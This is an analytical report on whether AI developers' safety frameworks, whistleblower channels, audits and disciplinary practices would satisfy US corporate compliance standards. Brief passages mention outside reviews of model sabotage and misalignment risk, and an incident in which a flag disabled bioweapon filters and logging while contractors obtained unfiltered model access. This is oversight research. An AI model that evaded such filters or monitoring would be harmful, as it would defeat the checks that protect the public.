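OpenAI has one policy for reporting both crimes and safety problems. Its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 covers employees, interns, agents and contractors, and separates "Misconduct" from "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). Both kinds of report can go through the anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 and its compliance team manages (OpenAI, 2026).

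| | Anthropic: breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Any possible breach of the policy | Fraud, bribery, failure to keep records under a legal hold, intentional breach of AI safety policies | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, weak safeguards, unsafe outputs |
| Who reviews it | Not named; the RSO has the job of addressing reports | Usually compliance, employee relations or security staff | Compliance staff with subject experts |
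| Formal investigation | Anthropic promises to investigate | Yes, if the allegation is credible and specific enough | No |
| Deadline | "Promptly" | Aims to acknowledge within 2 business days; update within 30 days | None stated |
| What the board hears | Quarterly updates on all reports | The Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations | The Safety and Security Committee may hear "as appropriate" |
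| Stated consequence | "Corrective action" | Possible discipline | None |

OpenAI's misconduct track comes closest of the three to the system §8B2.1 requires. It plainly covers fraud, bribery and money laundering, and OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case. Staff may follow up 30 to 45 days after some investigations, including those into retaliation, to ask the person who reported the problem whether anyone has retaliated against them.

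The safety track is weaker because OpenAI says the review of a safety concern "is not considered a formal investigation". Reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision, or made it, with enough information. If an employee had complained through this track that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke the Preparedness Framework, the reviewers could have closed the case without deciding whether it did, once they had established that the Safety Advisory Group considered the question.

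There is good reason to handle some concerns without a formal investigation. Researchers often disagree honestly about how dangerous a model is, and an investigation would make a colleague a suspect for holding a different opinion. But whether someone ran a required test is a question of fact that an investigator can answer.

The two tracks also overlap confusingly. OpenAI counts any violation of an AI safety law as misconduct, but a violation of its own AI safety policies only if intentional. A careless breach of the Preparedness Framework is therefore a safety concern, while a careless breach of the Frontier Governance Framework should count as misconduct because SB 53 makes that framework binding. An employee who discovers a missing test can't be expected to know whether a colleague skipped it on purpose, so the compliance team should establish the facts before choosing a track.

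AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the January revision at least partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. Employees still had no stated way to appeal or to take a case directly to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI gave no figures on how the system was performing. If OpenAI collects such figures internally, prosecutors would find them more useful than the policy.

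Much less is public about Google DeepMind. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Alphabet's group-wide code of conduct covered Google DeepMind's staff, but that only fragments of the whistleblowing rules were public. In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies.

AIWI thinks this makes it unlikely that their systems are stronger than OpenAI's, but the inference is weak because a company can run a good hotline without publishing its rules. Section 8B2.1 requires the company to publicise the system, but the people who need to know about it are its employees and agents, whom it can reach through training and an internal website. Google DeepMind could meet the requirement without publishing anything more, though outsiders could not check whether it had.

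### OpenAI's exit agreements

Even with a good hotline, employees may stay silent if they have signed contracts that seem to forbid them from speaking. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's employment, nondisclosure and severance agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported. Workers also had to give up their federal right to whistleblower compensation, which regulators sometimes pay to people who report violations. One whistleblower said the contracts sent the message that "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators".

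Longterm Wiki, an online reference site and a weaker source, reports that departing employees could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, a threat that could deter almost anyone from speaking out.

These were allegations, but prosecutors now specifically consider the kind of practice they describe. In September 2024, the Justice Department added questions to the ECCP about whether companies "employ practices that chill reporting", according to Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*. OpenAI had introduced its Integrity Line that April. If the allegations were correct, it was offering an anonymous hotline while its contracts discouraged people from going to the authorities. I expect the contracts would matter more than the hotline, because employees read a document that could make them lose their shares more carefully than a notice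 about a hotline.

OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. AIWI links the publication to revelations about OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses, which restrict criticism of the company. Under the 2026 version, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not tell OpenAI first. The policy names the SEC and links to the California Attorney General's hotline. These improvements would help little at sentencing for an offence committed in early 2024, before OpenAI made them.

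OpenAI's confidentiality agreements still protect trade secrets, except when an employee makes a legally protected disclosure. Such terms are normal, but nearly everything about an unreleased model could be a trade secret, so employees would need training with realistic examples to know what they could tell a regulator.

Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, signers may still disclose that the clause exists.

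### What SB 53 adds

Since January 2026, California law has limited what developers can put in these contracts. Under section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, or retaliate against those who do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and may take it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate.

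Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer does not have to share it with that person.

An employee who sues over a dismissal must first show that retaliation probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A developer without dated records of the employee's performance would struggle to meet this demanding standard.

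Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That could mean most of the technical staff or only a small safety team. An older California law protects all employees who report violations of the law, including violations of SB 53, but neither law generally covers contractors. The state can fine a developer only $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee who sues successfully can also recover damages.

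A reporting channel that did only what SB 53 requires would probably fail §8B2.1. The guideline requires the channel to be open to agents, which SB 53 does not, and agents can be independent contractors, whom developers often use to test their models. The guideline also requires a channel for reporting crimes, while SB 53 requires one only for catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act. An accountant who discovered a bribe would therefore need another way to report it.

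Falling short of SB 53 would be worse. AIWI found that OpenAI's January policy did not expressly promise monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy. If it does not do them, a prosecutor could cite note 2(B), which covers failure to follow standards set by regulation. The prosecutor would not have to argue about relevance, because the Commission already requires a reporting channel.

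Even with these protections, an employee might sensibly avoid the internal channel. The Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, don't protect people who report internally but not to the SEC. AIWI also cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure doesn't measure how risky internal reporting is, because about 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblower cases in 2021 also began with an internal report, and a company can retaliate only against someone it knows about.

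### The search for penalties

Anthropic's promise of "corrective action" could mean retraining someone, changing a procedure or firing an executive. The governance rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy do not specify which breaches deserve which response. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for employees to escalate incidents and for legal and compliance reviews, but states no penalty for breaking it.

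OpenAI is more specific in its Raising Concerns Policy, which says retaliation can lead to dismissal. For other misconduct, the investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. This process could easily lead to different penalties for the same conduct. A junior engineer's manager may have no reason to protect them, while a senior executive's manager may be the chief executive, who also wanted the model released on time. The compliance team would need to compare outcomes and challenge any that looked too lenient.

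None of these documents ties pay, promotion or shares to following the safety framework. Prosecutors may ask how much of an executive's pay depends on ethical conduct, and whether the company can take back a bonus after a violation. This is especially important when employees own shares in the developer, since a successful release can make them richer and a delay can cost them money. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, and it could hold back part of its executives' bonuses until the reviewers had finished.

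The published examples of noncompliance are mostly too minor to test a disciplinary system. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and replaced some of the tasks specified for testing autonomy. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed one set of tests to establish the safety margin in its policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It changed the policy and improved its tracking, and did not mention discipline.

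Not punishing anyone seems fair, since two of the rules were ambiguous by Anthropic's account, and punishing people for small mistakes that the company found and disclosed itself would teach them to hide the next one. But the company should record its reasoning, because it is in a better position if it can show why it chose not to punish someone than if it never considered the question.

CBS News reported that OpenAI fired several safety researchers in October 2026 over an alleged breach of trust. A prosecutor would want to know whether any of them had raised concerns beforehand and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did something similar. If one of the fired researchers had made a report protected by SB 53 and sued, OpenAI could have to meet the demanding standard of proof described above. No developer is publicly known to have disciplined anyone for breaking its safety framework.

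A framework that lists no penalties is weak evidence that nobody would face one. Large employers normally set out penalties in a code of conduct or employee handbook, which they often don't publish. OpenAI refers its staff to such handbooks, and Google DeepMind's staff are subject to Alphabet's code. Most American technology companies also employ people "at will", so they can dismiss them without proving a particular offence. A company may be unable to announce whom it has punished for privacy reasons.

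A developer would need more than the power to fire people to show that its discipline is consistent. It would have to show that employees knew they could be fired for breaching the safety framework, and one sentence in the code of conduct would be enough to tell them. It would also need anonymised records of past cases, including some involving senior people if any had broken the rules.

### When a safety report is also a report of a crime

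A safety officer who receives a report of a broken rule mainly wants to know whether the model is dangerous and how to fix the problem. Someone investigating a possible crime also has to determine who knew about it, what they intended and what evidence the company must keep.

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a colleague changed a failed test result in a report to a federal agency. The safety team might repeat the test, correct the report and close the case within a week. That would fix the technical problem, but the colleague may have committed fraud. By the time a lawyer heard about it, the team could have overwritten the original logs, and the colleague's manager could have discussed it with everyone involved. The company would also have less time to decide whether to report itself.

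OpenAI is better placed to catch this because its compliance team manages the anonymous line for both kinds of report. At Anthropic, the report might go to the RSO, who could be an excellent scientist and still miss the signs of fraud. At either company, someone with legal training should read every safety report within a few days and record whether it might involve a crime. If it might, an investigator from outside the team should take over, and the audit committee should hear about it. A fraud complaint about a test result should also reach the safety officer quickly, because the model may be more dangerous than anyone thought.

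Employees may report less if they think every concern goes to the company's lawyers. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, that those lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". A developer could reduce this risk by having compliance staff who report to the board instead of the general counsel review concerns first, and by telling employees plainly whose interests the company's lawyers represent.

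## Testing whether a framework works in practice

Employees can report only the problems they notice, so a company has to test its own controls to find the others. The third basic question in the ECCP, whether a program works in practice, is largely about how well the company does this testing.

### What prosecutors look for

Prosecutors usually ask whether a compliance program works because someone has already committed a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice tells them that misconduct does not "by itself" mean the program was ineffective. Even a bank with excellent controls will occasionally employ someone who steals. If the program caught the misconduct early enough for the company to report it and repair the damage, prosecutors should treat that as "a strong indicator" that the program was working.

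How a company discovers misconduct matters a great deal when prosecutors judge its compliance program. Suppose an engineer falsifies a safety test. If an internal audit finds the altered log within a month, the company can cite this as evidence that its program works. If a journalist finds it two years later, prosecutors will ask which audits should have caught it and whether anyone carried them out.

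They also look at the company's wider record:

- **Audit:** how the company decides what to audit and how often, what the auditors found, and whether the board followed up.
- **Control testing:** whether anyone had tested the controls in the area where the misconduct happened.
- **Root causes:** which controls failed, whether the fault was systemic, and why the company missed earlier warnings.
- **Revision:** whether the company changed its program after its own misconduct or a competitor's.
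- **Track record:** whether the program had prevented or detected other misconduct.

The root-cause analysis has to be "adequate and honest". Beyond concluding that the engineer was dishonest, the developer would have to explain why one person acting alone could alter a log and why nobody compared the log with the published result. Prosecutors also consider how long the misconduct lasted and how senior the people involved were.

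### Testing the model and auditing the staff

AI developers test their products constantly, but an evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen provides information about the model, not the compliance program. To learn whether the program works, someone has to check that staff ran the evaluation on time, used the methods the framework requires, and sent the result to the right person. A company could skip half its tests and still release a harmless model, or follow every rule and discover that its model is very dangerous.

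Prosecutors mostly need the audit. If the case concerned something the model did, such as an intrusion, they would also care about the evaluation, which could show what managers knew before it happened.

Developers promise audits less often than evaluations. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's tally state when they will test their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. The table combines the paper's findings with Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's newer framework.

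| Developer | Testing the models | Checking that staff followed the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Reports every three to six months, plus extra analyses of much more capable models | Regular internal reviews; an outside review of procedure about once a year |
| OpenAI | Reports on capabilities and safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group; some outside testing | Legal and compliance reviews under the Frontier Governance Framework; no outside audit of adherence promised in the Preparedness Framework |
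| Google DeepMind | Evaluations against its capability thresholds | Governance reviews of unspecified scope |
| Meta | Tests based on specific threat scenarios | No internal audit specified |
| Microsoft | Repeat evaluations at least every six months | Independent internal audit, though its scope is unclear |
| G42 | Evaluation results to senior management at least every six months | Internal audits and a yearly external audit |

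Google DeepMind and Meta have updated their frameworks since then, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to set up audits. Illinois will require outside audits of large developers from 2028.

Anthropic limits its yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A check on whether employees followed the policy is close to the evidence a prosecutor would look for under the ECCP, though it may disappoint safety researchers because the reviewer does not have to decide whether Anthropic's models are safe. The review's main weakness is that the reviewer can only hold Anthropic to the procedures it has written, which barely cover ordinary crime.

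Outsiders have also begun to examine how developers use AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes what its models can do, which safeguards it has in place, how much risk remains and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. Most of this concerns the product. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

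In part of each report, Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those in the previous report, goals it missed, and decisions to start using powerful models internally between reports. A prosecutor should read this part first, because it tests the program by comparing what the company said it would do with what it did.

Anthropic must get a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge whether Anthropic was right. GovAI calls that threshold a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to order a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

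The rules for a full review are good. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly unredacted report, and can publish criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

So far, Anthropic has mostly relied on METR for outside review. In a 2025 pilot, METR and an internal team both endorsed Anthropic's assessment of the risk but doubted some of the evidence, and Anthropic substantially revised its threat models as a result. METR (2026) then reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text.

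In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The disagreement would probably help Anthropic with a prosecutor, because a company that gives a critic non-public material and lets it publish an unwelcome conclusion has a better check than one whose reviewers always agree.

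METR's latest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was lighter and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but the veto is still a problem because the public might never learn of a review that Anthropic blocked. METR expects different terms in future.

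Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies a zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's rules for a full review, which it adopted after the version they scored, come much closer to such a promise. But the Trust did not order a full review of the August report. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least order one next time.

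Anthropic also had its own model Mythos 5 compare part of the draft with internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), this took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. That is candid, but a prosecutor would ask why the company published before dealing with criticism it accepted.

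### Failures that developers disclosed, and some they did not

Anthropic reviewed its policy's first year and found the four minor lapses it disclosed in October 2024, including the late round of tests. It responded to one by starting to track gaps in its testing methods, and to the other three by changing or clarifying the policy.

Each change may have been sensible. Anthropic said it had learned that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance. A prosecutor would readily credit the better tracking but would want evidence that the old rules had been unworkable.

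Anthropic disclosed a far more serious failure in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without a process that could stop even a less sophisticated attacker. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging.

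This was probably a policy breach as well as a technical fault. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required either strong general safeguards or, for internal use, safety testing, trusted users, access controls and monitoring. The contractor platforms had weak vetting and no logs, so they seem to have met neither requirement.

Nobody has suggested that Anthropic committed a crime, but the episode shows how the ECCP's questions would apply. Anthropic would do badly on detection, because the gap lasted eleven months. During that time it published its February report without considering the platforms as a source of risk, so an outsider reading the report could not have found the problem. Somebody could have found it with a simple control test, by sending a forbidden question through every route to the model and checking whether the filter blocked it and the log recorded it.

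The investigation was much better. Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from tests that deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5 having missed nothing, so a prosecutor would want to know whether people had also read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

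Anthropic also revised its published rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and it says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. Few companies volunteer such a statement. This one would help show that Anthropic had analyzed root causes honestly, but it would also put managers on notice, so if a similar gap appeared in 2027, they could not claim that nobody had imagined one.

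The same report describes actual misconduct. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at its vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had apparently missed it. The contractors seem to have acted for themselves, so Anthropic is unlikely to be criminally liable for their conduct under respondeat superior.

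Later in the summer, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed two more incidents partly to an operational security failure and announced plans for an independent review with METR. OpenAI opened its own review of the Hugging Face intrusion.

At other developers, outsiders have more often been the ones to point out possible departures. A watchdog made the disputed allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework also included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds.

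Anthropic has published more about its own failures than its competitors have, so its higher count of known failures does not mean it breaks its rules most often. A prosecutor could subpoena the companies' internal records and compare them, which the public cannot do.

### What outside scores can measure

Without those records, independent assessors mostly have to work from documents. Stelling and colleagues, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Companies scored lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One or two researchers did the initial scoring,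 and two more checked it for consistency.

The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. These scores are low, but the standard was deliberately ambitious. The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies lacking rules that at least one competitor has already adopted. The gap was widest in governance, where the best combination would score 75% and the median was 20%. This is awkward for developers because governance is where they could most easily borrow from other industries, and prosecutors know the area well.

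The table compares some of these scores with the grades for safety frameworks in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

| Company | Overall score, 2025 | Governance score, 2025 | External audit score, 2025 | Institute's grade for framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 50% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 90% | Not graded |
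| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | D |

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, earned the best score for external audits. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the rewritten version.

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies more broadly. Seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence and the companies' survey answers. The institute averages the grades and keeps each expert's marks confidential. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

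The two assessments rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. Stelling and colleagues found a similar difference between their assessment and another scorecard, and attributed it to their focus on explicit promises. Meta had made more specific promises about modelling risks and monitoring released models, while other assessors also gave credit for safety research and published test results.

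A written policy can show that a company thought about a problem, made someone responsible for it and committed to something specific enough to check, but not that anyone did the work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. They also did not judge whether a promised process was any good, so a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to matter.

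The scores are also of limited use to a prosecutor because neither assessment was designed to measure how well a company prevents crime. A defence lawyer could cite a high score as evidence of industry practice, but a developer with a B- could still have no controls on what its executives tell investors.

### When a revision counts as a lesson

Prosecutors give credit for "revisions to corporate compliance programs in light of lessons learned". Anthropic's repeated revisions to its policy show how hard it can be to tell whether a change applies a lesson or weakens a commitment. The last column of the table is a judgement about how each change affected what Anthropic had to do.

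| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests and less specific methods; new internal reports and criticism | Frequent tests were rushed, and fixed methods go out of date | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities do not fall into neat levels | Mixed |
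| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause; new Risk Reports and public safety goals | One company cannot control the risk from the whole industry | Mixed |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear | Little change |
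| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can order outside reviews and must approve reviewers | None in the change log | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Higher threshold for novel weapons | Closer match to the threat of concern | Looser |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff must see unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Mixed |

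Version 3.4 was still the newest on Anthropic's policy page in early December 2026.

The change in version 3.3 would probably interest a prosecutor most. According to The Next Web, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Three months later, Anthropic reported that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better. But if the old wording would have required stronger safeguards for those models, Anthropic would need to show that it made the change for technical reasons, not because a model was about to meet the old threshold.

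Critics have focused on Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company had already softened before 2026. Under the May 2025 version, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It still promised to pause the training of more capable models if necessary. Version 3 replaced this unilateral promise with conditional ones. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk in a way Anthropic has not yet matched. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. An auditor would find it hard to prove a breach because the answer depends on what rival companies are doing in secret.

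Anthropic makes a serious argument that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could end up in front. But Anthropic also says it was preparing for a situation that "has not yet arisen". The ECCP encourages companies to deal with emerging risks, but Anthropic was acting on a prediction about competitors, not on a lesson from misconduct or a failed control. Its Risk Reports are better evidence that it learned from experience, because they grew partly out of the 2025 pilot.

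OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that restricting a dangerous capability in its own models may prevent little harm once a rival has made that capability widely available.

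This reasoning makes some sense for catastrophes, because a filter on one company's model may not save anyone if terrorists can get the same help elsewhere. It makes very little sense for a company's own crimes. A company that starts bribing officials commits a new crime even if a competitor already bribes them, and a prosecutor would not accept the competitor's conduct as a reason to weaken controls on bribery.

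The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel described the industry's retreat from pause pledges as a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems even if they were "demonstrably unsafe". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's findings suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement. Stelling and colleagues worry that companies that measure their risk against one another's could lower their standards together.

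Even so, the panel's average grade for Anthropic's framework rose after version 3, from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B- in July. The experts may have given more weight to the added detail and the promised audits than to the dropped pledge, but no one can check this because their marks are confidential.

Stelling and colleagues also credit Anthropic with explaining its decision at length. They contrast this with xAI, which in 2025 dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places without a clear justification. A weaker rule is still weaker when a company explains it publicly, but prosecutors can compare the explanation with the company's internal emails.

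### The problem of cosmetic compliance

Legal scholars have long suspected that companies write rules mainly to impress the authorities. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that courts and regulators were reducing liability for companies that had compliance programs, despite little evidence that the programs reduced misconduct. A company could buy the visible parts, such as a code, a training course and a hotline, without changing its conduct. The law would then deter too little crime, and companies would spend heavily on programs that did not work.

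Krawiec also argued that when legislators leave a law vague, companies and their advisers fill in the details to suit themselves. SB 53 fits this description because it lets developers choose their own thresholds.

Some evidence suggests that safety frameworks do affect company decisions, at least at the leading companies. OpenAI delayed expensive training runs when Astra approached a threshold, and Anthropic published facts about its contractor platforms that it could have tried to keep quiet. Companies do not usually accept such expense and embarrassment for the sake of appearances. The criticism that frameworks are only for show fits xAI better. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so its thresholds had no practical effect.

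Researchers have looked for better ways to tell a real compliance program from a cosmetic one. Hui Chen, a former compliance expert at the Justice Department, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argued in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018) that companies often measure the wrong things. For example, a company may report that 95% of its staff completed a training course, but that doesn't show they learned anything. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting its evaluations without asking whether any of them changed a decision.

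For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes also tested programs directly by contacting the reporting hotlines of about 250 companies. Roughly a fifth had obstacles such as disconnected phone numbers or broken web addresses, yet these companies could all have shown a prosecutor a policy that included a hotline. Similarly, Anthropic's filters worked in most places but not on the contractor platforms.

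Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than a thousand American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may simply attract more reports. But it suggests that prosecutors should be less reassured by an empty log of framework violations.

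A developer could collect similar figures about its framework. It could record how often staff finished every required test before a release decision, how long each failed control went unnoticed, and how many decisions changed because of a test or review. It could also plant problems, such as a missing test result or a forbidden request from a contractor's account, and see whether anyone caught them. To make these figures useful in a criminal case, it would have to run the same checks on ordinary controls. For example, it could give the staff who approve public statements a safety claim that the test results contradict.

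## How safety programs have helped and hurt companies in past prosecutions

Records like these helped the investment bank Morgan Stanley avoid prosecution in 2012. Garth Peterson, a managing director in its Chinese real estate business, had encouraged the bank to sell part of a Shanghai building to a company that he said belonged to the local government. A Chinese official, a Canadian lawyer and Peterson himself actually controlled the buyer, which paid less than the market value, giving the three an immediate paper profit of more than $2.5 million. Peterson pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the accounting controls that Morgan Stanley had to maintain under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials.

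According to the Justice Department's *Former Morgan Stanley Managing Director Pleads Guilty*, the bank had trained Peterson on this law seven times between 2002 and 2008 and reminded him to obey it at least 35 times. It had trained groups of staff in Asia on its anti-corruption policies 54 times. Its compliance staff monitored transactions, audited employees at random, tested for illicit payments and investigated new business partners. The bank reported the matter itself and cooperated, and prosecutors took no action against it. The lawyer Thomas Fox told Compliance Week that the department had never before declined to pursue a company whose employee had broken this law.

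Probably few AI developers could produce such exact figures for their safety frameworks. A developer that wanted similar treatment would need to know who attended training on the framework, when they attended, and what the training covered.

Even with those figures, an AI company might not do as well as Morgan Stanley. Peterson was cheating the bank by selling its property for too little, so prosecutors would have struggled to show that he acted even partly for its benefit, as respondeat superior requires. But an engineer who hides a failed safety test to meet a launch date is trying to help the company. Prosecutors also gave the bank's self-reporting and cooperation as reasons for not charging it, so it is impossible to tell how much the program alone helped.

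### Safety warnings at Boeing

Boeing's case began with two crashes of its 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Two Boeing technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a new flight-control system while the agency was deciding how much extra training pilots would need. Boeing wanted the FAA to accept a short computer course because flight simulator sessions would have cost airlines much more.

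In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but suspended the charge under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and to run a compliance program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations.

On 14 May 2024, the department declared that Boeing had broken this agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" such a program. In an attachment to the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), prosecutors acknowledged that Boeing had made its compliance department more independent and capable. But they said the program did not extend far enough into the factories, where workers create the records Boeing relies on when it certifies to the FAA that an aircraft is safe to fly. The table compares three of their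 complaints with similar failures that could happen at an AI developer.

| Problem Boeing knew about | What prosecutors said it failed to do | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Workers did assembly steps out of order, which made defects more likely | Treat this as a fraud risk as well as a safety risk, and include compliance staff in the assessments | Testers find a dangerous ability, but nobody checks whether the company's statements about the model are still true |
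| Workers removed parts without recording it | Involve compliance staff enough in finding the causes | Engineers switch off a safeguard for a test and keep no record of whether they restored it |
| Workers signed off steps that nobody had completed | Test whether new training had worked, despite hundreds of internal reports | Staff mark an evaluation as complete without running it |

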